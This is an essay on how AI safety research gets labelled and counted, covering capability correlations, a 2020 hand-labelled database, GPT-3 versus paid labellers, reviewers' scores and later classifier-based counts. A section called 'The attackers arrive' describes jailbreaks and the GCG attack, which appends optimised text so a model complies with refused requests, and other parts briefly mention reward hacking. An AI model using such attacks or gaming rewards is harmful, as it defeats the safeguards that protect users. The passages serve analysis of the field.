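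Ren and colleagues accept that correlations can change, and recommend rechecking them as training methods develop. They suspect that ANLI and ImageNet-A measured something distinct from capability in earlier models and came to track it only later. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how an informed reader should have labelled a robustness paper in 2019. At the time, it may have been reasonable to see a benchmark that larger models now do well on as a separate problem.

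A more basic difficulty is that the method evaluates benchmarks, while people want to label papers. Scores on ETHICS rise with capability, but a researcher could still find a technique that improves a model's score without making the model more capable at anything else. Comparing the same model with and without the technique would show this. Ren and colleagues recognise that such comparisons work and that anomaly detection researchers commonly make them, but they worry that others will skip them once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but not to reject a paper that includes a proper comparison.

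Their verdict on scalable oversight seems too harsh for a similar reason. They found that scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, have a 77.7% correlation with capability. This is expected, since more capable models answer more science questions correctly. But an oversight experiment uses the questions to test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do, which the model's own score does not measure.

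High correlations are more useful for deciding what to work on next. If a safety problem is shrinking as models grow, safety researchers can probably leave it to others, but they should check where the trend is heading as well as how closely the points follow it. In the ImageNet example, anomaly detection improved with accuracy, but the trend ended at 88%.

### The attackers arrive

Adversarial robustness has had a clearer purpose since chatbots arrived. Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and people try to get round the refusals with tricks called jailbreaks. One automated attack, GCG, uses information from inside the network to find text that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a request. Ren and colleagues describe it as the direct counterpart, for language, of the image attack that Mądry and colleagues used.

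This makes the 2017 paper look more like safety research now than it did when it appeared. Gilmer and colleagues were also right about the attackers. Ren and colleagues tested models with 1,405 jailbreak templates that people had written and used in the wild, and people who write such prompts can type whatever works, without limiting themselves to small changes in somebody else's text. A defence against invisible changes to photographs is of little direct use against jailbreaks, but testing every defence with the strongest available attack is useful for both.

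### Side effects that benchmarks miss

A method can speed up AI without raising any capability score. Habryka's argument that RLHF made chatbots fit to sell also applies to robustness, since a defence against hostile users might be all a company needs before it releases a model. Self-driving cars are an even clearer example, because they can't go from prototype to product until they cope with unusual roads.

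As Christiano's reply to his critics implies, that is no reason to withhold the safety label altogether. But a score of zero for capabilities externalities shows only that the method didn't make the model better at the tests, and the method could still have hastened AI in other ways.

Usefulness can also be a merit, because a safety method protects people only if developers adopt it. Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize existing work on adversarial robustness for greatly reducing ordinary accuracy. A company that has to choose between a network with 95.2% accuracy and a more robust one with 87.3% will often choose the first. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to make safety features that reduce performance less.

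But their measurements can penalise exactly that work. A paper could, for example, raise the ordinary accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 93% and leave its accuracy under attack at 45.8%. Compared with the earlier robust network, the new network has the same safety score and a capability score almost six points higher, so the paper looks like capabilities research. Compared with the ordinary network that companies use, the new network loses about two points of accuracy and gains a great deal of robustness, so the paper looks like safety research. The second comparison seems fairer if companies would otherwise have used the ordinary network, and the first if they had already adopted the robust one.

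## Counting safety papers by hand

Benchmark scores can help label a method, but theorems, essays and policy reports have no benchmark. A donor who wants to know how much safety research a group produced in a year has to label everything the group published, including these. Riedel and Deibel did this for their 2020 database, largely by hand. A random sample of their labels is public, so others can check how their rules worked in practice.

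### What went into the database

Jess Riedel volunteered his time and, as he told Alex and colleagues, paid Angelica Deibel $20 an hour of his own money. They wanted to help donors and to lay the groundwork for later projects, such as a regularly updated review of the field. They asked the safety organisations for lists of their research, and almost all replied. They also emailed some authors, searched Google Scholar and worked through existing reviews and reading lists.

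An item had to meet four conditions:

- Motive: a paper was out if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI.
- Content: the paper needed something substantial about safety and not only about capabilities. Papers on self-driving cars usually failed this condition, while papers on the foundations of decision theory for AGI usually passed.
- Audience: the authors had to be writing for other researchers.
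- Quality: the bar was very low, and peer review was unnecessary. A blog post, however, needed some standing in the community.

Riedel and Deibel used the motive rule to keep the database manageable, since far too many papers are merely relevant to safety. They leaned towards including speculative papers, where it is hard to tell safety research from anything else.

About 930 items met these conditions. Riedel and Deibel tried to be complete only for the papers, books and reports that safety organisations produced in 2016–2020, which account for about 360 of the items. The other 570 or so are older items, blog posts and work from elsewhere. They also divided the database into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and policy.

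Riedel and Deibel also kept rejected papers, under the tag "NotSafety", and tagged borderline cases "AmbiguousSafety" so that someone could reconsider them. This is good practice, because readers can see what a count leaves out. But "NotSafety" covers only papers that the pair had imported from someone else's review or bibliography and then rejected, so a typical reject is a paper that another compiler had thought worth listing.

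None of the four conditions concerns a paper's effect on capabilities. A paper could speed up AI a great deal and still be included if its authors were worried about transformative AI and it had some safety content. The database therefore measures how much safety-related research was published by people with that worry. A donor can't use it to judge whether that research advanced safety more than capabilities.

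### The fall in 2020

Riedel and Deibel expected the number of technical papers to grow from year to year, but it fell. The middle row of the table is the difference between their two published counts.

| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| From everyone else | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| Total | 92 | 82 | −11% |

The top row alone could mislead a donor about how much the field shrank. It falls by almost a third in a year, but gains elsewhere offset more than half of that loss. Including blog posts and other web content would turn the fall into a rise (Riedel and Deibel give figures of 125 for 2019 and 161 for 2020), although a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and they had collected posts haphazardly.

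How much of this could be luck? If papers appear at random at a steady rate, the gap between the two years in the top row would typically be about

√(73 + 50) ≈ 11 papers.

The actual gap of 23 is about twice the typical gap from chance, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 4% of the time. For the total, the typical gap is about 13, so a fall of 10 is unremarkable. One team often publishes several papers at once, so large swings are more common than calculated here. Still, Riedel and Deibel saw the drop at all four of the largest contributors (CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI), and they thought it was systemic.

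Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations for the fall and were satisfied with none. Most of the fall was in conference papers, which suggested the pandemic as a cause, but conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year. They might also have missed recent work, because researchers take time to report papers to their employers and a review article can't list papers that came out after it. They thought this effect might be large, but it should also have reduced the meta-safety count, which did not fall.

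Their method of dating papers should have had the opposite effect. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date if a journal or conference later published it. For example, the side-effects paper by Krakovna and colleagues first appeared in 2018 but is in the database under 2019. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision-theory paper from MIRI, had been available since at least 2017 but counted towards 2020. The latest year therefore includes both new preprints and older ones that a journal or conference had just published, so its count should overstate that year's new work. If so, the drop in new work may have been larger than the table suggests.

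Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive" and warned readers to trust the 2020 figures even less than the rest. They also dropped their plan to track how each organisation's output had changed over time. That was the right decision, even though donors would have found that comparison the most useful.

### Fifty labels

The public sample has 28 items labelled "TAI safety research" and 22 labelled "not TAI safety research". Only 13 of the 28 are traditional publications from 2016–2020, the kind that could appear in the yearly counts. Of the other 15, eight are blog posts and seven are from before 2016.

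Most of the labels are easy to accept. Riedel and Deibel included a paper on agents that tamper with their own reward and excluded one on robots that learn to walk by imitating animals. They also excluded a 2017 *New York Times* article about AI safety researchers, because it was written for the public, and "Existential Risk and Growth", an economics paper that names AI as one of several possible catastrophes.

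Riedel and Deibel's labels for two papers from 2020 are harder to explain. They labelled "Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences", by Daniel Brown and colleagues, as safety research, but not "Feature Expansive Reward Learning", by Andreea Bobu and colleagues. Both papers are about learning a reward from people, and neither abstract mentions advanced AI.

Brown and colleagues started from the problem that many different reward functions can fit the same human judgements. Their method draws a large sample of the functions that fit, 100,000 of them in five minutes on a laptop, and then checks how an agent would do under each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A scores 5 under every sampled function, while agent B scores 10 under 90% of them and −20 under the rest. B's average is

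0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7,

so B looks better than A. But a designer who wants to be 95% sure of a decent result should choose A, because there is a 10% chance that B is a disaster. The same comparison can expose reward hacking, since an agent that exploits a flaw in one reward function will often do badly under others.

Bobu and colleagues worked on a robot that can't interpret a correction because its reward function lacks the relevant feature. For example, a robot arm that carries coffee may have learned to keep the cup upright but have no feature for distance to a laptop. When its owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, nothing in its reward function explains the push. Their robot then prompts the owner to teach it the missing feature. The owner guides the arm from positions where the feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to positions where it is absent, and the robot adds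 what it learns to its reward. In tests on a robot arm, the learned reward generalised better than one from a standard method.

Both papers are about safety in topic, because a robot whose reward leaves out something its owner cares about has the same problem as the robot that broke the vase. There is a good case for excluding both on motive, since roboticists would want these methods even if nobody expected transformative AI. Affiliation doesn't explain the difference either. One of Bobu's co-authors, Anca Dragan, ran a laboratory at Berkeley, and a review of the time listed another paper the two wrote with colleagues in 2020 as CHAI's safety research.

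The most likely explanation is the papers' wording. Brown and colleagues put "safe" in the title and reward hacking in the abstract, while Bobu and colleagues wrote about learning from less data. If so, Riedel and Deibel inadvertently penalised authors for how they presented their work, which their rules were meant to prevent. The difference may also be an ordinary inconsistency between two decisions made months apart.

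### A doomsday paper without AI

"How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?" (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, is a stranger inclusion because it is about physical disasters that could destroy the Earth, such as the collapse of the vacuum or a microscopic black hole. The Earth's survival doesn't show that these disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the ages of planets and the relatively late formation of the Earth to calculate that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

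The argument is ingenious, but it concerns disasters from outside, whereas people would build transformative AI. Riedel and Deibel excluded a 2020 paper that used similar reasoning to estimate how rare intelligent life is. Perhaps they included this one because of Bostrom's name and the word "doomsday". The label is almost certainly a mistake by their own rules, but it doesn't affect the yearly counts, which start in 2016.

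Other doubtful inclusions could affect those counts. "Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning" (2019) reports a tournament in which teams predicted people's choices in economic experiments. Stuart Russell is one of its many authors, and an AI system that learns what people want needs some model of how they choose. That makes the paper relevant to safety, but relevance isn't enough under the motive rule. "Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice" (2018) lets a teacher override an agent before it does something undesirable. The paper gives agents that already share an environment with people as its motivation.

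Together with one of the two reward-learning papers and the "Circuits" page, that makes about five of the 50 sampled labels, or 10%, that a strict reader could dispute. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 3% to 22%. A steady error rate would make every year's count too high or too low, but it would not explain the drop from 73 papers in 2019 to 50 in 2020. To produce that drop, Riedel and Deibel would have had to judge the 2020 papers more strictly than the 2019 ones, and nothing in the sample suggests that they did.

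### GPT-3 against paid workers

RAFT, the 2021 benchmark by Alex and colleagues, is a different check on the labels. For the human score, five paid workers labelled each of 100 items, and their most common answer was used. The workers had the written rules and the 50 public examples, and could search the internet. GPT-3 received a short version of the rules and some of the same examples, then labelled the remaining 1,639 items.

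| Who or what assigned the labels | Agreement with Riedel and Deibel (F1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.656 |
| GPT-2 | 0.612 |
| Paid workers | 0.609 |
| A program that counts words and phrases | 0.556 |
| GPT-3 without any examples | 0.362 |
| Always the more common label | 0.344 |

An F1 score falls when a labeller applies a label wrongly or leaves it off where it belongs. Alex and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the two labels. Since the labels are almost equally common, tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.61 means roughly six labels in ten are right.

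GPT-3 outscored the workers on only three of the benchmark's eleven tasks, including this one. However, a score based on 100 items has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the gap of 0.047 could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that neither did well. GPT-2, a much weaker model, also matched the workers, which suggests that a good part of the models' and workers' success came from obvious cues such as the word "alignment" in a title.

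The workers may have scored low because Riedel and Deibel applied their rules consistently but used knowledge of the field that the workers lacked. Or Riedel and Deibel may have applied the rules unevenly, in which case nobody could have predicted the labels well. Either would produce a score of about 0.6, so the low score doesn't show that the labels are unreliable. To find out which happened, a second expert would have to label the same papers without seeing the first labels. Alex and colleagues used only non-experts in their comparison, but hoped that somebody would later collect scores from experts.

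GPT-3's score is also poor evidence that a model can judge motives. Alex and colleagues left author names and web addresses out of the prompts, so GPT-3 worked mainly from titles and abstracts. It did far better than chance, so the labels follow a pattern in that text, but much of the best evidence about motives is found elsewhere.

With only the rules and no examples, GPT-3 hardly did better than always giving the more common label. This partly reflects the model's limits, since it did badly on most of the benchmark's tasks without examples. Still, anyone who wanted to reproduce the database would be wise to study the examples as well as the rules.

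### Larks's yearly reviews

Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in investment, had reviewed the field every December since 2016. He also wrote for donors, but judged each organisation's research against its budget instead of counting papers. For each group, his 2020 review gave a short, often blunt opinion of each paper, then listed what the group had spent and how long its money would last. He published his own choice of recipients in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their minds first.

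Larks gave each paper a topic tag, and one of the tags was "Capabilities". He used it for a paper in which OpenAI extended its scaling laws from text to images and other data. He filed OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper under "ValueLearning", and liked its test of how hard one can train against a reward model before the results get worse. He assigned these tags in the year the papers appeared, two years before ChatGPT, and they agree fairly well with the labels the intent test gives today.

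Larks also used versions of two other tests. He considered safety research less valuable if it also improved capabilities. And he saw less reason to fund results that companies would produce anyway, such as safer self-driving cars. Neither consideration affected whether a paper got into Riedel and Deibel's database, so the database could include papers that Larks considered a poor use of donors' money.

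The two sources sometimes conflict over the same paper. Larks covered the study of how rare intelligent life is, which Riedel and Deibel had rejected. But he was reviewing each organisation's output, not ruling on what counts as AI safety, so covering a paper was a weaker endorsement than a label in their database. Riedel and Deibel accepted a workshop report on explaining machine learning to outsiders, which Larks tagged "NearAI", for near-term issues that he generally doubted had much to do with existential risk. His tag seems more accurate than their label.

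A review like this depends heavily on one person's time and taste. Larks covered only a sample of CHAI's work because it published so much, and he apologised to researchers whose work he had missed. He found MIRI very difficult to evaluate because of its secrecy, and he did not check all the proofs in the papers he praised. He was also not independent of the database. Riedel and Deibel used his earlier reviews to find papers and thanked him for his feedback. He thanked Riedel for comments on the 2020 review and quoted the database's citation rankings.

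### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, judged whole areas of research. That spring, he and David Krueger had written a long report on how 29 research directions bear on existential risk (CHAI, 2020, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*). In November, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten established areas out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is the value of an ordinary contribution to the area, whoever ends up using it. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

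| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
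| Learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Many readers of the forum where Critch posted this would have called several of the areas near the bottom the core of AI safety. Preference learning, which includes the work on reward models, gets 1. Critch thought companies would mostly use it to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He extended the point to AI alignment in general, arguing that systems that do what their users want will go into use sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He marked down robustness for the same reason, and added that researchers in the area seldom think about how society will use their results.

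He rated learning with several agents low because companies would probably use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might learn to cooperate with one another and leave people out. Agent foundations has a low score for helpfulness because others could misuse its results, but the highest for education. Critch's reason for taking the theory seriously is partly arithmetic. People will hand tasks to AI systems millions of times. To be just 55% sure that a million such events all pass without disaster, each has to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, since

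0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55.

Critch gave interpretability, fairness and accountability high scores largely because he thought they make regulation feasible. He argued that governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible. If nobody knows how to make an AI system explain its decisions, a company can dismiss a law that requires explanations as unrealistic. Once researchers have published a method, that excuse is much weaker.

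Daniel Filan commented on the post that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. Established firms, for instance, often shape the rules to keep out competitors. Larks similarly thought Critch too ready to welcome regulation regardless of its quality. This seems a fair criticism of the scores for fairness and accountability. It weakens the case for interpretability less, because developers can also use interpretability to find faults in their own systems.

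### Does better research only bring the release forward?

Christiano, whose work on reward learning had just received a 1, pressed Critch on the assumption behind his low scores. Critch treated reliability as almost the only thing that decides when a company releases an AI system. Suppose a company will release its system once reliability reaches 5 on some scale. Reliability is now 3 and rises by 1 a year, so the release is two years away. If researchers find a method that adds 2 points, the company releases the system immediately, and the research has changed the release date but not how reliable the system is at release.

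Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose instead that the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 10, and that both start at 3 and rise by 1 a year. Without the research, it releases the system after two years, when both are at 5. With 2 extra points of reliability from the research, it releases the system after one year, with reliability at 6 and speed at 4. The system comes out earlier but is also safer.

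Critch replied that he did disagree, and that treating reliability as the only factor was roughly right. Neither offered data. Critch's assumption fits self-driving cars better than chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a warning that it sometimes gave wrong answers, so the company had not been waiting for perfect reliability.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about where the danger lies. Christiano argued that if developers can control what their systems are trying to do, those systems are less likely to do things nobody wants. Critch answered that more of his worry came from other sources. He thought that even if everyone had an obedient and powerful AI system, society could still become too complicated to govern, or competition could lead to disaster, so obedience to each user doesn't make society as a whole any safer. Someone who shares Christiano's view of the danger should therefore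 give preference learning a much higher score, even if they accept everything Critch wrote about its commercial uses.

Scores for whole areas are also hard to apply to single papers. In Bobu and colleagues' method, a robot learns what a person wants from their physical guidance, so the work belongs to both preference learning, which gets 1, and human–robot interaction, which gets 6. Critch's own examples of good work in human–robot interaction include a paper on learning people's preferences for how a robot should handle objects.

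The low score for preference learning has held up well as a forecast. Critch wrote that he expected the area "to take off", as deep learning had in the previous decade, and to need no further help by 2030. Two years later, reward models helped OpenAI turn a language model into a mass-market product. Critch did not predict the chatbot, and his post came too late to serve as a warning for the 2017–2020 papers. But it shows that an informed reader could already identify commercial products as the main use of preference learning.

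## Counting safety papers with classifiers and language models

Riedel and Deibel sorted papers by hand, which limited how many they could cover. Later projects used software to search much larger collections, and their counts of safety papers for 2019 range from nine to several thousand.

### Papers that cite one another

In 2022, CSET looked for safety research on its map of the scientific literature, which groups papers into clusters based on their citations. Two researchers chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" and any word beginning with "interpretab". They left out "distributional shift" because it appears in so many areas of machine learning.

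The search found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword. The researchers read titles and kept 13 of the clusters. They then read a random sample of abstracts from each and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the papers looked relevant.

These eight safety clusters contain 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the clusters that are mostly about AI. By CSET's estimates, the share of papers relevant to safety ranges from less than two-thirds in one cluster to 96% in another, which leaves roughly 12,500 relevant papers.

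Reward learning fit the safety label least well. Much of the work in its three clusters was meant to make robots more responsive to individual users, and the most cited paper is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations.

The method also missed papers that almost anyone would include. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is in none of the eight clusters. It is the second most cited work in a ninth cluster, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity is Near*. CSET described this cluster in an appendix but left it out of the total because it is not mainly technical research. CSET also warned that reward-learning papers using deep reinforcement learning may be in an ordinary reinforcement learning cluster, and the 2017 preferences paper is that kind of paper.

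### A classifier trained on staff labels

ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory run by CSET, set out to label papers individually. It defines AI safety research as work meant to make AI systems work well in real-world use, "with minimal adverse side effects". This covers robustness, explainability and alignment with human values, but also biased data, user training and ways for people and robots to work together. ETO made the definition broad so that it would include most people's idea of the field.

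ETO's *Documentation* describes how it built the classifier. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to safety or not. To find out whether people could apply the definition consistently, other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. If two people each marked three articles in ten as safety research at random, they would still agree on

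0.3² + 0.7² = 58%.

ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on keywords or dates, and used them to label a larger set of articles to train the classifier. The staff's labels matched 73.1% of the classifier's safety labels, and the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that the staff had marked as safety research. Because some rules used publication dates, the classifier may have learned that newer articles are more likely to be about safety, in which case the method itself would produce some of the growth it reports.

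The error rates may also be worse for AI research in general. ETO took some of its labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety papers were probably more common among them than in the whole literature, and rarer papers are harder to identify accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 out of a million AI papers are about safety. The classifier finds 8,000 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,900 papers. It then flags 17,900 papers in total, about 1.8% of the literature, and more than half of them are not about safety.

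ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared in 2017–2022, making up 2% of AI research, and that the yearly number grew by 315%. The update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated that about 45,000 appeared in 2018–2023, still about 2% of AI research, and that the yearly number grew by 312%.

The newest data cover 2019–2024. ETO's *AI safety* reports that 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, have an American author, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly a tenth of AI research in the same years. That implies about two million AI articles, of which nearly 3% were about safety.

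These releases are not reliable evidence of a trend. The share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30% to 21%, even though each six-year period shares five years with the next. The drop to 21% implies that the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829, yet ETO also shows American output growing. ETO improved its records of where authors work between those last two releases, and much of the fall probably comes from that change.

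### A language model that reads abstracts

A 2026 project used a smaller collection and a narrower definition of AI safety. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at three major machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, defined as work on frontier AI and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

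| Conference year | Labelled as safety | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

The model also sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. Interpretability has the most papers (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). The other eleven topics share 267 papers, including 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 27 on agent foundations and only nine on control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic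 in 2020–2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

The project published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone who doubts a label can check the reasoning behind it. ETO's classifier, by contrast, gives labels without reasons. But the project's write-up includes no error rate, and the early counts are so small that a few mistakes would distort them. If the model wrongly flagged one paper in a thousand as safety research, about three of the nine safety papers it counted for 2019 would be errors.

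### Why the figures for 2019 are so far apart

Three of the counts can be compared for the last two years of the period.

| Count | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| ETO (estimated) | about 3,900 | about 5,100 |
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers | 92 | 82 |
| The 2026 project | 9 | 26 |

ETO's yearly figures are rough estimates, based on its total of 30,000 articles for 2017–2022 and an assumed steady growth rate. Even so, its figure for 2019 is about 430 times the project's.

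Most of that gap has nothing to do with the meaning of "safety". If 3,900 articles were 2% of AI research, ETO was searching about 195,000 articles from 2019. The project was searching 2,701, so ETO's collection was about 72 times larger. ETO also called 2% of its articles safety research, against the project's 0.33%, which is about six times the share. Multiplying the two gives

72 × 6 ≈ 430.

The three conferences are selective, and much safety research never goes to them. Riedel and Deibel included preprints, reports and workshop papers. For example, the side-effects paper by Krakovna and colleagues is in their database as a workshop paper, so the project could not have counted it. At most nine papers from 2019 can be in both the project's count and Riedel and Deibel's. The two counts are therefore consistent, even though one fell between 2019 and 2020 while the other nearly tripled, but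 neither is much of a guide to the whole field.

Some of the remaining sixfold difference comes from how the two define safety research. ETO includes work on fairness and explainability, while the project puts most of that work in separate classes.

The project's share for 2019 may also be low because the project applied a 2026 definition to older abstracts. In 2019, researchers mostly wrote about image classifiers and simulated robots, and had no reason to write about jailbreaks or frontier models. The abstract of the 2017 preferences paper, which is too old for the project to have counted, shows the problem. It describes the need to "communicate complex goals" to reinforcement learning systems but never mentions safety or alignment. A researcher writing up the same experiment today would probably use both words.

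The project is even more likely to have missed papers on adversarial robustness. CSET found a cluster of 4,406 papers that were almost all about adversarial examples, and the subject was popular at the big conferences by 2019. The project lists adversarial robustness as a safety topic, yet it found only nine safety papers of any kind for that year. The model must have put nearly all the robustness papers into other classes, perhaps because they were about photographs rather than frontier AI.

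This matters for the project's main result, a 25-fold rise in the share of safety papers. If a 2019 definition would have found 90 safety papers that year, the share would have started at 3.3%, and the rise to 8.3% would be only 2.5-fold. Much of the growth is surely real, since hardly anyone could study jailbreaks before there were chatbots. Measuring how much would require people who remember the older vocabulary to label a sample of the 2019 papers.

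The denominators also differ. CSET divided by all the papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, including papers that were not about AI themselves. ETO used a model to decide which individual papers are about AI. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways to do this and found that a model trained on experts' labels did much better than the alternatives. A stricter test for AI research would leave fewer papers to divide by, which could raise the safety share even if the number of safety papers stayed the same.

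### Motive and subject matter

ETO and the 2026 project sort papers by subject, whereas Riedel and Deibel also required a motive. In the comments on their announcement, Riedel explained that by motive he meant that the topic stood out from other possible topics because it was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI. He was not referring to the authors' altruism.

One commenter tested this with the example of verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a network will behave well for a whole range of inputs. He imagined a small group at MIRI that worked on verification and got little attention from other academics, and whose papers would probably get into the database. It was much less clear that the database would include the early papers that made the subject take off, which came from two university groups.

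Riedel and Deibel tried not to penalise researchers who avoid mentioning transformative AI. Riedel admitted that this was hard for a non-expert, because MIRI would spell out the connection to transformative AI, which made it easier to see but might also mislead him into thinking it was stronger than it was. When he noticed such an inconsistency, he preferred to leave out both groups.

A count by subject avoids this problem, since two papers with the same method should get the same label whoever wrote them. But it also includes work by people who only wanted a more reliable product, so a donor can't tell from ETO's total how many researchers are worried about transformative AI. The 2026 project offers some evidence, because it also searched for links to known safety organisations and funders. It found them for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 (about 16%) of the 954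 papers from 2026 that it could check.

### Five papers under three sets of rules

The definitions are easier to compare on particular papers. Four of the five papers in the table appeared in earlier sections. The fifth is "Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks", a 2018 paper from DeepMind. It attacked several recently published defences with better methods and reduced the networks' accuracy to nearly zero.

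Three entries are Riedel and Deibel's own labels. The one for "Circuits" comes from *TAI Safety Research*, the public sample of their database on Hugging Face. The other two come from an earlier version of that sample, which is still in the file history there. Every other entry is an interpretation of the written rules, and the classifier or language model might label those papers differently.

| Paper | 2020 database | ETO | 2026 project |
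|---|---|---|---|
| "Concrete Problems" (2016) | Safety | Probably not safety, as a research agenda | Safety by subject, but not counted (a preprint from before 2019) |
| The preferences paper (2017) | Safety (actual label) | Safety, as reward specification | Probably safety by subject, but not counted (before 2019) |
| "Circuits" (2020) | Not safety (actual label) | Safety, as explainability | Probably safety by subject, but not counted (in an online journal) |
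| The scaling paper (2020) | Not safety | Not safety, as a general gain in accuracy and efficiency | General capabilities, and not counted (a preprint) |
| "Adversarial Risk" (2018) | Safety (actual label) | Safety, as work on adversarial inputs | Either safety or reliability, but not counted (before 2019) |

The strangest omission under a strict reading of ETO's rules would be "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that did most to define the field for machine-learning researchers. The rules ordinarily exclude research agendas, and Krakovna (2016) called the paper one in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. They also make a paper less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to define questions for future research, and Amodei and colleagues describe theirs as "a list of five practical research problems". Leaving it out makes some sense if the aim is to count solutions,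 but it makes the total a poor measure of influence.

The classifier may count this paper as safety research despite the rule, because it learned largely from keywords and the title contains "AI Safety". It could also miss "Circuits", which the written rules would include, because the paper's one-sentence abstract contains none of the usual words for explainability. Anyone can check, since ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset describes a public file with the classifier's labels for individual papers.

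The 2020 database includes "Adversarial Risk" but not three other items about adversarial examples from the same early sample. One of these, "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies", showed that small changes to an image can also fool agents trained by reinforcement learning. Neither paper's abstract mentions transformative AI. Perhaps Riedel and Deibel saw a difference between testing defences and demonstrating an attack, or perhaps DeepMind's name helped the first paper. OpenAI researchers co-wrote the second, so a safety organisation's involvement wasn't enough to get a paper included.

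All three sets of rules leave out the 2020 scaling paper. ETO's rules come closest to describing it, because they exclude work on the accuracy or efficiency of AI systems in general, even if that work has some indirect relevance to safety. A paper can't qualify under any of the three on the argument that a scaling law helps people prepare.

The 2026 project counted none of the five papers. Three predate the years it covers, and the two from 2020 did not appear at its three conferences. Of the four reward-learning papers from 2017–2020, only the one on better summaries appeared at one of those conferences in the years covered. The project's low figures for 2019 and 2020 therefore measure how rarely work that a reader in 2026 would describe as safety research appeared at those conferences, not how much important safety research existed.

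### Why a ratio of papers is not a ratio of effects

In 2026, the project found 999 safety papers and 10,980 others, or about 11 other papers for every safety paper, down from about 300 in 2019. This drop may not mean that safety research is catching up with capabilities research.

A safety share of 2% does not mean that the other 98% of papers are all capabilities research. The project classifies work on fairness, reliability and explainability separately. The remainder of ETO's larger collection also includes many articles on AI in medicine, most of which probably do little to make AI systems better at tasks in general.

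Even if papers divided cleanly into safety and capabilities, a count would weight them all equally, regardless of their effects. Suppose researchers publish 10 safety papers and 90 capabilities papers in each of two years. In the first year, every safety paper adds 1 unit of safety and every capabilities paper adds 0.1 units of capability, for totals of 10 and 9. The second year is the same, except that one of the safety papers also introduces a training method that adds 20 units of capability. The totals are now 10 and 29, but the ratio of safety to capabilities papers is still 1 to 9.

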